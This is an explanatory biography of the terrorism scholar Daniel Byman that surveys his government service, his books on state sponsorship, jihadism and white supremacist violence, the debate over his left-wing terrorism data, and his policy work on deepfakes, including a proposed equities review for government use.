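# Daniel Byman: career, books on terrorism, and work on deepfakes and AI

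## Who is Daniel Byman, and what posts has he held?

Daniel L. Byman (born 1967) is an American political scientist who studies terrorism, counterterrorism and the Middle East. He is a professor in Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service. He also directs the program on terrorism and irregular warfare at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research organization in Washington. Most of his nine books are about terrorist groups and the governments that fight or sponsor them. Since 2023 he has also written about artificial intelligence (AI), which CSIS now lists among his subjects. He wrote first about deepfakes and then, in a July 2026 brief with the computer scientist V.S. Subrahmanian, about AI and the future of terrorism.

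Byman has studied how terrorists recruit, plan and get caught since the 1990s, as a scholar and in government, including on the staff of both national investigations of the September 11 attacks. His degrees are in comparative religion and political science rather than engineering, but whether a new technology helps terrorists depends a good deal on how they operate.

Byman uses "terrorism" to mean attacks or plots by a nonstate actor that seek a political end and a psychological effect on a wide public. By that definition, a government cannot itself commit terrorism, though it can sponsor a group that does. Counterterrorism is what governments do to prevent, disrupt and respond to terrorism. A deepfake is realistic fake audio, video or imagery of a person made with machine learning.

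### Education and early career

Byman earned a B.A. in comparative religion from Amherst College in Massachusetts in 1989, with prizes for public speaking and for scholarship in his subject. From 1990 to 1993 he was a political analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency. His Georgetown University faculty profile, *Daniel Byman*, lists his employer only as "the U.S. government". Byman (2016), in a curriculum vitae with entries up to January 2020, names the agency and adds that he was the lead political analyst on several Middle Eastern countries, covering their domestic politics, stability and foreign policies.

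He finished a doctorate in political science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1997, under Myron Weiner. His dissertation, *Preventing the recurrence of ethnic conflict*, drew lessons from the Middle East about how to stop ethnic conflicts from breaking out again, and he published a book on the same problem in 2002. He wrote an article on the logic of ethnic terrorism in 1998, but most of his early publications are about Iraq, the Persian Gulf, air power and civil war.

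Also in 1997 he joined the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the U.S. government and military. He stayed until 2002 and became research director of its Center for Middle East Public Policy. He led teams of five to thirty people and briefed senior officials and officers on the results.

On September 11, 2001, Byman was in RAND's Washington office, near the Pentagon. In an interview for Georgetown University's *25 years after September 11, terrorism scholars reflect*, he recalled that he was meeting colleagues about a terrorism study when they heard a very loud noise, which was American Airlines Flight 77 flying low toward the Pentagon. He knew of al-Qaeda from its bombing of two American embassies in 1998, but he had expected the next big attack to happen overseas and to kill hundreds of people, rather than the 2,977 killed on September 11.

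### The September 11 investigations

In February 2002 the House and Senate intelligence committees agreed to investigate the attacks together in the Joint Inquiry. It was the first time permanent committees from the two chambers had joined in a single inquiry. Its members wanted to establish what the intelligence agencies knew or should have known beforehand, identify any systemic problems that had hindered the agencies, and recommend improvements. They had about a year, and their charter covered only the intelligence agencies. The staff, 24 people by December 2002, reviewed almost 500,000 pages of documents and conducted about 300 interviews.

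The agencies never had a report that gave the time, place and nature of the attacks, according to the House and Senate Intelligence Committees' *Joint Inquiry into Intelligence Community Activities Before and After the Terrorist Attacks* (2002). They did have several pieces of information that nobody put together. In early 2000 the CIA had information that two al-Qaeda associates, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, were traveling to the United States, and it repeatedly failed to put them on watchlists. Critical information about the two men, who later became hijackers, went unused for as long as eighteen months. While they lived in California, they had numerous contacts with a longtime FBI informant. The FBI's San Diego office, which handled him, had received none of the intelligence about the two men, so it never asked him to find out more.

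There were other missed leads. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned headquarters that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools, but headquarters did nothing. In August the FBI's Minneapolis office, working with the immigration service, detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whom agents suspected of planning a hijacking. Nobody at the FBI seems to have connected him with the Phoenix warning or the alarming reports that had arrived all summer.

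The committees also found broader problems behind these lapses. The government had no comprehensive strategy against bin Laden. Agencies shared too little information with each other and sometimes internally, they had no reliable sources in al-Qaeda's inner circle, and their readiness in the languages most important to their work on terrorism was 30 percent. Most officials expected an attack abroad, as Byman had, although reports of possible attacks inside the United States had come in since 1998. The FBI's counterterrorism chief testified to the inquiry that he had put the probability that an attack would come abroad at 98 percent, according to the House and Senate Intelligence Committees' *Findings and Conclusions*. The committees wrote that no one will ever know whether better work would have prevented the attacks.

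Byman led the inquiry's "look-back" team and worked on CIA issues, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Commission Staff* page. Byman says the team assessed what the agencies had done against terrorism since 1986, when the CIA set up its Counterterrorist Center. He also says he identified systemic problems, recommended changes, organized hearings and briefed members of Congress. His team therefore probably contributed to the findings on systemic faults, but the committees named their staff without saying who worked on which finding, so his share in any one of them is unknown.

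In November 2002 Congress and the president created the second investigation, the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States, or 9/11 Commission, with five Republican and five Democratic members. The law gave it a much wider brief than the first, covering law enforcement, diplomacy, border control, terrorist financing, commercial aviation and Congress's own oversight as well as intelligence.

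Byman first came to the Commission as a witness, speaking at its opening public hearing on March 31, 2003, as a Georgetown professor giving only his own opinion. His statement is the best evidence of what he personally took from the Joint Inquiry. In *Meeting the Threat of Terrorism after September 11*, Byman (2003) argued that no single step would have stopped the attack. Al-Qaeda was an exceptionally hard target, with a core of perhaps a few hundred skilled and secretive people inside a much looser network of tens of thousands.

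Byman judged the CIA fairly favorably. Its officers had warned senior policymakers in good time who the enemy was and how lethal it meant to be. He attributed much of what went wrong to organization. The director of central intelligence was nominally head of all the agencies but controlled perhaps 15 percent of the intelligence budget, so when he "declared war" on al-Qaeda in 1998, few agencies outside the CIA changed their priorities. Byman was more critical of the FBI. Its agents concentrated on convicting the people behind the last attack, information stayed in case files and antiquated computers, and the bureau, in his judgment, did not realize how little it knew about al-Qaeda's activities in the United States.

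Byman then blamed both the Clinton and Bush administrations for failing to act on the CIA's strategic warning. The 1996 bombing of the Khobar Towers barracks in Saudi Arabia and the 2000 attack on the destroyer USS Cole killed 36 Americans, and the United States responded with rhetoric. It let al-Qaeda keep its sanctuary in Afghanistan, where the group built what Byman called an army. It also did little to stop fundraising and recruitment on American soil and took few defensive measures at home. He urged the commissioners to judge counterterrorism policy as a whole, not just by the number of terrorists killed or arrested.

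The statement needs some care as evidence about the CIA, because Byman had worked at the agency and told the commissioners that he was working with its Counterterrorist Center before the attacks. He vouched for the people there, saying, "No one was sleeping on the job." That experience gave him knowledge few academics had, but also a reason to judge the agency generously. He gave the watchlist failure one sentence, which blamed the whole intelligence community, whereas the Joint Inquiry had named the CIA.

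He then served on the Commission's staff in 2003 and 2004. The staff page lists him as a consultant, while the final report lists him as a professional staff member. He worked on U.S. counterterrorism policy, particularly relations with Middle Eastern countries, intelligence gathering and covert action. Indiana University's *Lee H. Hamilton 9/11 Commission Papers, 2003-2005* lists the subjects of the Commission's nine staff teams. His duties would fit at least two of them, intelligence and international counterterrorism policy, but it is not clear which team he belonged to.

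The 9/11 Commission's members and staff reviewed more than 2.5 million pages of documents and interviewed more than 1,200 people in ten countries. The commission concluded in 2004 that the institutions responsible for borders, aviation and national security had not understood how grave the threat was. It described fault lines between foreign and domestic intelligence, and between and within agencies. The Joint Inquiry, which the commission thanked for helping it get started, had found much the same. The commission's best-known phrase for the problem was a "failure of imagination." Its 41 recommendations included a single national intelligence chief and a single counterterrorism center, according to CNN's *September 11 Commission Fast Facts*.

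In the 2026 interview with Georgetown University, Byman praised the report's writing and added that he "did not hold the lead pen." He also recalled that trying to stay bipartisan had at times meant softening the text to reflect disagreements among the commissioners. He seems to think this was worthwhile, since he called the balance they struck excellent.

### Georgetown, the think tanks and Lawfare

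Byman joined Georgetown as an assistant professor in 2003, became an associate professor in 2005 and has been a full professor since 2009. He also holds an appointment in the Department of Government. He directed the Security Studies Program, which trains master's students, and its research center from 2005 to 2010 and again from 2022 to 2025. In his first term the program had over 300 students and a budget of more than $6 million. From 2015 to 2020 he was vice dean for the School of Foreign Service's undergraduate program, which had more than 1,300 students.

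From 2013, Byman was lead instructor of "Terrorism and Counterterrorism," an open online course that Georgetown offered through edX, a platform for university classes. Byman says over 20,000 people enrolled. The course covered the history of terrorism, the groups then active, and the intelligence, legal and military sides of fighting them. It also included a simulation.

For most of this time he also held a part-time post at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He became a fellow of its Middle East center in 2003 and was the center's research director from 2011 to 2016, managing the work of ten fellows and visiting fellows. He was still a senior fellow there in early 2020. His Brookings page, *Daniel L. Byman*, now lists him as no longer affiliated but gives no departure date. That page and some other online biographies still list him as director of the Georgetown program,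 but according to Georgetown University his second term ended in 2025.

Byman testified before congressional committees sixteen times between 2005 and 2017, on subjects including Iran, Hezbollah, al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and the handling of detainees. Judging by the titles, none of the testimony was about technology.

Since 2015 Byman has been the foreign policy editor of Lawfare, an online publication on national security, law and policy. He commissions and edits a weekly series of essays on foreign policy. From 2016 to 2018 he also wrote a column there every two weeks.

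He has also advised the State Department as a member of its International Security Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts who give independent advice on arms control, nonproliferation, military affairs and other international security matters. He was a member in June 2023, when CSIS (2023) announced that he was joining the think tank. Both CSIS and Georgetown now describe his board membership in the past tense, so biographies that call him a current adviser are wrong or out of date. Neither gives the year he joined the board or the year he left.

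CSIS hired him that month as a senior fellow in its Transnational Threats Project, which studied terrorist networks and the covert activities of countries such as Russia, Iran and China. Seth Jones, who ran the center's international security work, said Byman would lead research on subjects from terrorism to Iranian and Russian irregular warfare. He did not list AI among them. Byman later became director of the Warfare, Irregular Threats, and Terrorism Program, though CSIS does not say when. Much of what he publishes there is still traditional terrorism analysis. In May 2026 he and his colleague Riley McCabe assessed the terrorist threat to the soccer World Cup, and in September they assessed the threat to the midterm elections. His AI brief with Subrahmanian came out between the two.

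## What do his main books argue about terrorism?

Byman's books cover subjects as different as Iran's support for Hezbollah and the history of the Ku Klux Klan. In most of them, he argues that terrorist groups have serious weaknesses and that how dangerous they become depends heavily on what governments do. A government can shelter a group, ignore it, wear it down over years, or overreact and win it new recruits.

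In 2002 Byman published *Keeping the Peace*, on lasting solutions to ethnic conflict. *The Dynamics of Coercion*, written with the legal scholar Matthew Waxman and published the same year, is about the limits of American military power. In 2007 he published *The Five Front War*, on how to fight the global jihadist movement, a loose collection of Sunni Islamist militant groups that includes al-Qaeda. *Things Fall Apart*, also written in 2007, with the Middle East analyst Kenneth Pollack, is about how to keep Iraq's civil war from spreading to other countries.

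### Why governments sponsor terrorists

*Deadly Connections* (Byman, 2005) argues that states still mattered a great deal to terrorism, even though al-Qaeda, which carried out the September 11 attacks, was not an arm of any government. Al-Qaeda had relied on Sudan's Islamist government and then on the Taliban in Afghanistan. Without the Afghan haven, an operation as large as September 11 would have been far harder.

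Byman defined state sponsorship as a government's deliberate help to a terrorist group with its violence, political work or survival. The help may be weapons, training, money, refuge, strategic direction or political backing. Sponsorship costs less than a conventional army and reaches far beyond the border, so even a fairly weak state can use it to destabilize a neighbor or push back against the United States. Some governments also sponsor groups for ideological or domestic reasons.

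Byman sorted governments into six groups. Boaz Ganor (2009), in a review titled *Deadly Connections*, counted this among the book's most important contributions.

- Strong supporters are highly committed to a group and have a lot to give it.
- Weak supporters have few resources to offer.
- Lukewarm supporters favor the cause but do little to advance it.
- Antagonistic supporters want to control the group or weaken its cause.
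- Passive supporters look away, usually because many of their own people favor the group.
- Unwilling hosts are too weak to stop the terrorists inside their borders.

The differences matter for policy because sanctions might change the mind of a strong supporter but won't help a government that has lost control of its own territory.

Byman drew on seven main cases: four active sponsors (Iran, Syria, Pakistan and Taliban-ruled Afghanistan) and three passive ones (Saudi Arabia, Greece and the United States). He counted the United States as a passive sponsor because it let the Provisional IRA raise money on American soil. Training was the most common form of help. Byman particularly emphasized sanctuary, because a group beyond its enemies' reach can recruit, train and plan safely.

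In Afghanistan, the usual balance of power between sponsor and group was reversed. The Taliban depended on al-Qaeda for money and fighters, so they could not easily drop the alliance even as bin Laden's attacks on the United States escalated, and it isn't clear that they wanted to. After September 11, they lost control of the country because of the alliance.

More often the sponsor has more power than the group and may use it to restrain the group. A government that fears retaliation has reason to limit its client's attacks, and Byman thought state support might make a group less likely to use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Sponsors also exploit their clients, as Syria did in the 1970s when it pushed one Palestinian group it backed to fight another, Fatah, in Lebanon's civil war. A group that takes a state's money may also lose credibility with its own public.

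Byman was cautious about how much outsiders can do to stop states from sponsoring terrorism. Pressure worked on Libya, but slowly. Iran and the Taliban were harder to influence because they based their claim to rule partly on supporting fellow revolutionaries. He advised governments to work out what a sponsor gains, offer it a way to stop that doesn't reward its past conduct, set priorities and stick to them, and accept partial progress.

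Byman paid unusual attention to governments that merely tolerate terrorists. In *Confronting Passive Sponsors of Terrorism* (2005), he wrote that open sponsorship had become rare since the Cold War, and that a state might help a group most by failing to police a border. In a later Brookings paper, written during George W. Bush's presidency, he called the apparent success of American policy "an artifact of bad list management." He complained that the official American list of sponsors still included Cuba and North Korea, although they had given terrorists almost no support in years. Pakistan, which aided the Taliban and groups fighting India in Kashmir, was not on the list.

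Gareth Stansfield, a scholar of Middle East politics, called the book's framework immensely valuable in *The nations that speak violence unto other nations* (Times Higher Education, 2006). He objected that its focus on the Arab and Islamic world could mislead readers about who sponsors terrorism. The objection seems fair, since all four active sponsors among the main cases are Muslim-majority countries and the Soviet Union gets only a passing mention. Byman also relied heavily on official and secondary sources, so his account of what sponsors wanted is partly inference. He may have had few alternatives, since these governments are so secretive.

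### Israel's campaigns and the foreign fighters

In *A High Price* (2011), Byman argues that Israel became very good at the tactics of counterterrorism but often did badly at strategy. In the 1982 invasion of Lebanon, for example, Israeli forces drove the Palestine Liberation Organization out of Beirut, but the long occupation that followed helped produce Hezbollah, which became a formidable enemy.

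In 2015 Byman published *Al Qaeda, the Islamic State, and the Global Jihadist Movement*, an introduction for general readers. Two years earlier, al-Qaeda's Syrian branch had split between members who stayed loyal to al-Qaeda and those who joined what became the Islamic State. The two groups' followers have competed, and often fought, ever since.

*Road Warriors* (2019) is a history of the jihadist foreign fighter movement, whose members travel to other countries to join armed groups there. The movement grew out of the war against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan in the 1980s. Byman drew on the book for "Misunderstanding 9/11," his chapter in *25 Years After 9/11* (Clarke and Broekaert, 2026), a collection published by the Soufan Center, a research organization.

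The chapter explains why such travelers worried governments so much. The CIA estimated that al-Qaeda trained perhaps 10,000 volunteers in Afghanistan before September 11. They learned bomb-making and counterintelligence as well as small arms, and made contacts that al-Qaeda later used. Many came because of a particular grievance, such as Chechnya, Kashmir or a repressive government at home, and their instructors taught them to blame the United States for all of these.

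But most foreign fighters do not go on to attack the West. The Islamic State drew more than 40,000 of them from over 80 countries, according to Don Rassler's chapter in the same volume. Some who had been to Syria took part in the attacks on Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016. Even so, Byman writes, most Islamic State attacks in the West were homegrown, and few came from Syria given the number of volunteers. Iraq's civil war led to no attacks on the United States or Europe.

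Chechnya is his example of what happens when governments ignore such differences. The most active Chechen groups, including those with foreign fighters, operated independently of al-Qaeda. After September 11, the United States still treated parts of Russia's war there as a front in its own campaign and gave Moscow diplomatic support.

Travel also gives governments their best chance to disrupt the movement. Once security services began watching the routes to the camps, people who tried to become foreign fighters were often more likely to be caught than those who stayed home.

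### White supremacist terrorism

By the time he wrote his next book, Byman thought jihadists were no longer the main terrorist danger to Americans. In *The White Supremacist Threat and Its Limits* (2022), an article drawn from it, he reported that homeland security officials and outside experts rated white supremacists the greater threat. White supremacists had recently murdered 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso and 11 at a synagogue in Pittsburgh.

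*Spreading Hate* (2022) argues that white power is now a transnational movement, dangerous but prone to failure. Byman traces it from the Klan and Europe's skinheads to the attacks in Norway, South Carolina and New Zealand. He also covers its ideas, music and use of social media, which spreads those ideas but gives investigators a significant source of intelligence.

His history of the Klan best illustrates how government action changes such a movement. Gabriel Schoenfeld describes it in *Breeders of Violence*, a review of the book in Persuasion. White supremacists murdered 41 civil rights activists between 1954 and 1969. Television footage made the violence a national issue, and President Johnson ordered a crackdown. The FBI filled the Klan with informants, planted false stories about its leaders' corruption and sex lives, and helped police departments remove officers who were members. Tax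 investigations, criminal cases and civil lawsuits did further damage, and the Klan never recovered.

The crackdown led to smaller, weaker groups, but they had less to lose and were often more violent. Eventually lone actors, who plan and carry out attacks without direction from an organization, did much of the killing. They are harder for the police to find than a mass movement, but Byman notes that they have failed at nearly everything they set out to achieve, and some "kill with no real logic." Small groups struggle too, because they have to recruit, raise money, buy weapons and train while hiding from the police.

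Byman's remedies included using more informants and wiretaps, bringing conspiracy charges more widely, doing prevention work in prisons, and removing extremists from social media. Schoenfeld called the book exceedingly well researched but was surprised that Byman said nothing about access to guns, an omission he considered serious. The omission seems odd, since so many of the worst attacks in the book were mass shootings.

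An earlier decline of the Klan had nothing to do with the police. In the early 1920s it had millions of members, including sixteen senators and eleven governors. It faded later in the decade, around the time Congress passed harsh limits on immigration. Byman thought the Klan shrank because its ideas had won, and white people who held them no longer needed an organization. He used similar reasoning three years later to explain a sudden fall in right-wing attacks.

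### The dispute over left-wing attacks

In September 2025 a gunman killed the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk. Later that month Byman and his colleague Riley McCabe published *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025), a CSIS analysis of 750 terrorist attacks and plots between January 1, 1994 and July 4, 2025. For each one, researchers recorded details such as the target, weapon, number of deaths and attacker's ideology.

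Byman and McCabe used much the same definition of terrorism that Byman uses elsewhere, but it is looser than the one in *Deadly Connections*, which required attackers to target noncombatants. They classed motives such as anticapitalism, black nationalism, environmental causes and anarchism as left-wing, and motives such as racial supremacy, misogyny, opposition to abortion and the belief that the government is a tyranny as right-wing. Violence against political opponents could be classed as either.

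| Period | Left-wing incidents | Right-wing incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–2000 | 0.6 a year | 21 a year |
| The following decade | 1.3 a year | 7 a year |
| More recent years | 4.0 a year (2016–2024) | 20 a year (2011–2024) |
| January 1 to July 4, 2025 | 5 in total | 1 in total |

Left-wing incidents outnumbered right-wing ones for the first time in more than thirty years. The five left-wing incidents included an arson attack on the Republican Party's New Mexico headquarters and an armed assault on an immigration detention center in Texas, where a police officer was shot in the neck. The single right-wing incident was the murder of the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband.

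Byman and McCabe stressed that left-wing violence had risen from very low levels and killed few people. Over the previous decade it had killed 13 people, while right-wing attacks had killed 112 and jihadist attacks 82. Ten of the 13 were police officers. Left-wing attackers often used arson, sometimes at night against empty buildings, and many had little skill. One fired several shots at a mayoral candidate in Louisville from point-blank range and only grazed his sweater.

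They attributed the growth in left-wing attacks to political polarization and hostility to President Trump. They suggested that right-wing attacks may have fallen because some extremists saw no need for violence while the administration was acting on their grievances, an explanation similar to the one Byman had given for the Klan in the 1920s. They also credited the prosecutions that followed the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. They acknowledged that they could not prove the link to Trump's policies and warned that right-wing terrorism could return.

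Critics objected first to the numbers. "Five is a really low case number," the extremism researcher Amy Cooter told Michigan Public (2025). Michael Jensen and his co-authors argued in *Correctly Assessing Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (Just Security, 2025) that a few events could overturn the finding, and that it was premature to announce a record with a quarter of the year left. They also noted that a White House spokesman had used a chart of the results to blame Democrats for a thirty-year high in left-wing terrorism. Byman and McCabe had advised against cracking down on peaceful organizations, but that advice got less attention than the headline number.

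The second objection, about classification, is more damaging. Jensen and his co-authors could not tell how CSIS had applied its definitions. They asked why it had left out a teenager active in neo-Nazi circles online, who allegedly killed his mother and stepfather as part of a plot to assassinate Trump. They listed at least four more cases that might count as right-wing, plus half a dozen attacks and plots at schools, which CSIS generally excludes because it considers the motives mostly personal. Adding the teenager's case and the four others would put the right ahead, six to five. Adding the school cases as well would bring the right-wing total to about twelve, which would mean no decline, although a fair comparison would require recounting earlier years by the same rule.

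Other coding choices would instead have raised the left-wing total. CSIS classed more than twenty attacks on Tesla cars and facilities as vandalism, and three attacks connected with the war in Gaza as ethnonationalist. If it had coded the Gaza attacks as left-wing, that total would have been eight.

So the claim that the left overtook the right depends on a few coding decisions. The longer rise since 2016 is better supported, since it covers 41 incidents, and so is the large gap in deaths. Jensen, who used to work on a rival database called Terrorism and Targeted Violence, preferred its broader picture. That database recorded 154 attacks and plots in the first half of 2025, up 85 percent from a year earlier, with motives from across the political spectrum. HSToday's *The Left-Wing Threat*, a later analysis of 556 far-left extremists, found no support for either a simple surge or a simple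 decline.

In a November 2025 article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Byman repeated that left-wing incidents were increasing and that the decline in other kinds might be temporary. According to the article's summary, left-wing violence remained far less lethal.

### The decline of global jihadism

According to CSIS, Byman published "The Rise and Fall of Global Jihadism" in *Foreign Affairs* on September 8, 2026. His chapter in Clarke and Broekaert explains why he thinks the danger to the United States shrank. Al-Qaeda's core organization has not carried out an attack in the United States or Europe for over a decade, and no terrorists have obtained a nuclear weapon. In 2004, the Harvard scholar Graham Allison estimated a better than even chance of a terrorist nuclear explosion in the United States within ten years.

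Byman now thinks that September 11 was an exceptional event, as the political scientist John Mueller had suggested in 2002. Officials and experts saw it as the start of something worse. They also gave too little weight to how well counterterrorism was working, a mistake Byman says he made too. Intelligence services around the world had made it much harder for jihadists to travel, raise money and plan, while drone strikes killed their leaders or forced them into hiding. Jihadists also spent much of their energy fighting each other.

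Byman has long thought that people overrate terrorists' skill. In 2010 he and the political scientist Christine Fair wrote an article in *The Atlantic* called "The Case for Calling Them Nitwits." He writes in the chapter that few terrorists can operate internationally and strike a guarded target.

In his account, the most damaging American mistake was trying to remake other societies. The war in Iraq killed 4,506 American service members and hundreds of thousands of Iraqi civilians. It also made terrorism worse, because the collapse of order there gave rise to the group that became the Islamic State. He criticizes the United States, much as he had criticized Israel, for overthrowing two governments with relative ease and then failing to build stable, friendly ones in their place.

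Other specialists are less sure that jihadism has declined. Clarke and Broekaert, who edited the volume, call the movement resilient. In the preface, Ali Soufan writes that al-Qaeda had about 400 men under arms on September 11, whereas American intelligence now estimates its strength at 15,000 to 28,000. Bruce Hoffman, in *The Shifting Landscape of Islamist Terror Since 2001* (City Journal, 2026), writes that efforts to protect the United States have succeeded but efforts to defeat the movement have not. Aaron Zelin, in *The Fate of Global Jihadism Today* (The Washington Institute, 2026), compares the situation to the 1990s, when jihadists built up sanctuaries and money while governments treated them as a manageable nuisance.

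Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Byman mainly counts attacks on the West, and he agrees that jihadists are "running rampant" in parts of Africa and have added to large death tolls in civil wars. The real dispute is whether those local groups will eventually attack the West. Byman answers that governments now watch and bomb terrorist havens they left alone before 2001, and that few havens were ever as useful as Afghanistan.

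That view puts less weight on sanctuary alone than he did in *Deadly Connections*, and Afghanistan is now a test of it. The Taliban returned to power in 2021 and appear to be sheltering al-Qaeda leaders again. The United States killed one of them, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in Kabul in 2022, and Byman knows of no reported plots against the United States or Europe from al-Qaeda's camps there. His optimism depends on that pressure continuing, and Clarke and Broekaert warn that Washington is already moving intelligence resources to other priorities.

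## How did he come to write about deepfakes, and what did he propose?

Byman does not seem to have explained publicly why he began writing about deepfakes. Judging by his publications, he came to the subject through his work on extremists' use of social media, with help from two people who knew more about the technology than he did.

Chris Meserole, a colleague of Byman's at Brookings, studied violent extremism and new technology. On August 3, 2019, the El Paso gunman posted a manifesto on the forum 8chan before he opened fire. Three weeks later, the magazine Majalla published *How Big Tech Can Fight White Supremacist Terrorism*, in which Byman and Meserole argued that technology companies had the tools to act and just needed to use them.

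In *Terrorist Definitions and Designations Lists* (2019), Meserole and Byman advised companies on how to decide which accounts belong to terrorists. Few companies can afford their own experts, so many borrow lists from elsewhere. A good list would be unbiased, cover the whole world and be updated in close to real time, but no existing kind did all three. Academic lists were careful but could be years behind. Civil society groups worked quickly but mostly covered one country. Governments, even democratic ones, listed some terrorist groups more readily than others. Meserole and Byman wanted companies, scholars, governments and civil society to build a shared database instead.

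Byman wrote more about AI itself in *Content Moderation Tools to Stop Extremism* (2022), which Lawfare published a few months before his first paper on deepfakes. Most of the debate was about whether to remove a post or leave it up, and he described the options in between, such as limiting how widely it spreads. He thought the big platforms needed AI because they make so many decisions, but he warned that automated systems were opaque and wrongly labeled Black users' posts as hate speech more often than white users'. He thanked Meserole for comments and disclosed that he consulted for Google, one of the companies he was writing about.

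The other collaborator was V.S. Subrahmanian, who heads the Northwestern Security and AI Lab. He built a system called TREAD, short for Terrorism Reduction with Artificial Intelligence Deepfakes, with the doctoral student Chongyang Gao and the undergraduate Alex Feng. The lab opened in October 2022, and one of its questions was whether deepfakes could destabilize terrorist groups, according to the Buffett Institute for Global Affairs' *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* (2023). This question was close to what Byman had studied for decades. The lab's December 2022 handout, *TREAD*, lists both Byman and Meserole as participants.

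The handout also recommended a "Deepfake Equity Process" for governments that want to use deepfakes. The proposal now associated with Byman was already circulating a month before his first paper on the subject, and it isn't clear which of the collaborators thought of it.

### Deepfakes in war

Brookings published *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, by Byman, Gao, Meserole and Subrahmanian, in January 2023. It opens by describing a video in which a fake President Volodymyr Zelenskyy told Ukrainians to lay down their arms. The video appeared briefly on the news website Ukraine 24 soon after Russia's full-scale invasion. The authors date it to March 2, 2022, but the news reports they cite are from March 17, so their date is probably wrong. Zelenskyy's office had warned of such a fake before the war and disowned this one immediately. The authors called it the first high-profile use of a deepfake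 in an armed conflict.

They used TREAD to show how easily others could do the same. TREAD relies on a generative adversarial network, in which two algorithms compete. A generator makes fake images from random noise, and a discriminator tries to distinguish them from real ones. The generator uses the result to make a better fake, and the cycle repeats until neither algorithm improves.

To prepare a fake, a person called the trainer records a video of 15 to 20 minutes. TREAD also needs a good headshot of the target and a recording of the target's voice. It then takes several hours to learn that pair of people. After that, the trainer can record any message in any language, and TREAD produces a video of the target saying the same thing. The demonstration showed the dead Islamic State figure Abu Mohammad al-Adnani speaking words that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had said in a real video.

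The Northwestern team built TREAD from free, open-source code. Byman and his co-authors estimated that anyone with a reasonable background in machine learning could build something similar, using hardware that might cost no more than $10,000. That estimate was soon out of date. In May, the same four authors wrote in a Lawfare article, *The Case for a Deepfake Equities Process*, that people with no training in programming could now make deepfakes with consumer apps.

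The Brookings paper lists eight uses of deepfakes in a conflict, many of them old tricks made more convincing. In 1939, SS officers in Polish uniforms seized a radio station and broadcast a message condemning Germany, which gave Hitler a pretext for war. A deepfake could create a similar pretext by appearing to reveal an enemy's invasion plans. It could also give false orders, show generals laughing at their own dead, or discredit a political leader. Deepfakes could also divide allies, polarize a society, weaken popular support for an army, and sow confusion.

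Even a real video can cause confusion. In Gabon, the president appeared stilted and expressionless in a video address, which may have been a deepfake, or he may have been ill. His critics questioned whether he could still rule, and soldiers attempted a coup.

When fakes are common, a guilty person can also dismiss true evidence as fake, a problem that the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the liar's dividend. The Buffett Institute gives an example from Malaysia in 2019, when a cabinet minister and his allies said that a compromising video was doctored, although an aide said it was authentic. The public had no easy way to tell whether the video was real.

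Byman and colleagues conceded that deepfakes will often fail. The Zelenskyy video was clumsy, influence campaigns have had mixed results, and audiences become more skeptical as they learn about the technology. But skepticism also has drawbacks, because soldiers who have learned to distrust video may hesitate to follow a genuine order.

### A review for governments

Most writing on deepfakes was about how to defend against them. Byman and his co-authors also asked when democracies should use them, and concluded in 2023 that they rarely should. They advised against using deepfakes in public propaganda, even in reply to an enemy's, because democracies depend more on an informed public. They also opposed using them to divide allies, polarize societies or undermine popular support.

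They were less strict about secret operations, where they expected governments to be strongly tempted to use deepfakes. The United States reportedly used a vaccination program in Abbottabad, Pakistan, to check whether Osama bin Laden lived there, and public trust in vaccination later suffered. They reasoned that a government willing to take that risk might also accept the risks of a deepfake.

They proposed an international code of conduct, perhaps under the United Nations. They admitted that countries already using deepfakes might not welcome it, but thought even those countries might want to protect industry and health care from disruption. They also proposed the Deepfakes Equities Process, a review across government agencies to decide whether to use a particular deepfake.

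Their model was the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the American government uses when it finds a software flaw that the manufacturer doesn't know about. The government can exploit the flaw against an adversary or tell the manufacturer, who can then fix it for everyone. Byman and colleagues explained the procedure in their May 2023 article. The agency that finds the flaw notifies a secretariat, which the National Security Agency normally runs, and the secretariat alerts ten agencies within one business day. Agencies that disagree try to reach a consensus and then vote. Any agency in the minority can appeal to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy.

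They acknowledged that the comparison has limits. A government discovers a software flaw but would have to create a deepfake. Almost anyone could retaliate with a deepfake of their own, and the original might mislead the government's own citizens.

### The seven factors

Byman developed the proposal in *Government Use of Deepfakes* (2024), a CSIS report with Subrahmanian and Daniel Linna, who teaches law and technology at Northwestern. They invented five scenarios and discussed them with six experts. Three were retired generals or intelligence chiefs, and the others were a former White House lawyer, a technology executive and a researcher at a European think tank. The sample is small and mostly from the security world, and the report gives the experts' opinions without their names.

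The authors concluded that officials should consider seven factors:

- how likely the deepfake is to work
- who will see it
- whom it might harm
- whether it is legal
- whom it portrays
- what it is for
- whether anyone could trace it to the government that made it

Byman and his coauthors start from the presumption that governments should not use deepfakes, mainly because discovery would damage a democracy's credibility for years, though rare exceptions might deserve serious consideration. All six experts opposed using deepfakes on a government's own population. The most support, from five of the six, went to a scenario in which a company plants fake designs in its own network to mislead thieves. A company can do this without a government, so the result is weak support for government deepfakes.

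The experts were more permissive about retaliation than the Brookings paper had been. Several were willing to answer a foreign government's deepfakes in kind, and the technology executive wanted to flood the internet with them. The authors worried that this would make the internet worse for everyone. In *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?*, published by Lawfare in May 2024, they suggested responding with clearly labeled fakes that show people how easy the deception is.

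That article also mentions the kind of case in which a deepfake might be most tempting. In it, Russia is about to invade a neighbor, and an intelligence agency proposes to plant a video of a Russian general voicing disloyalty to President Vladimir Putin. The authors discuss parts of this case without giving a verdict. Only some of the seven factors favor the plan.

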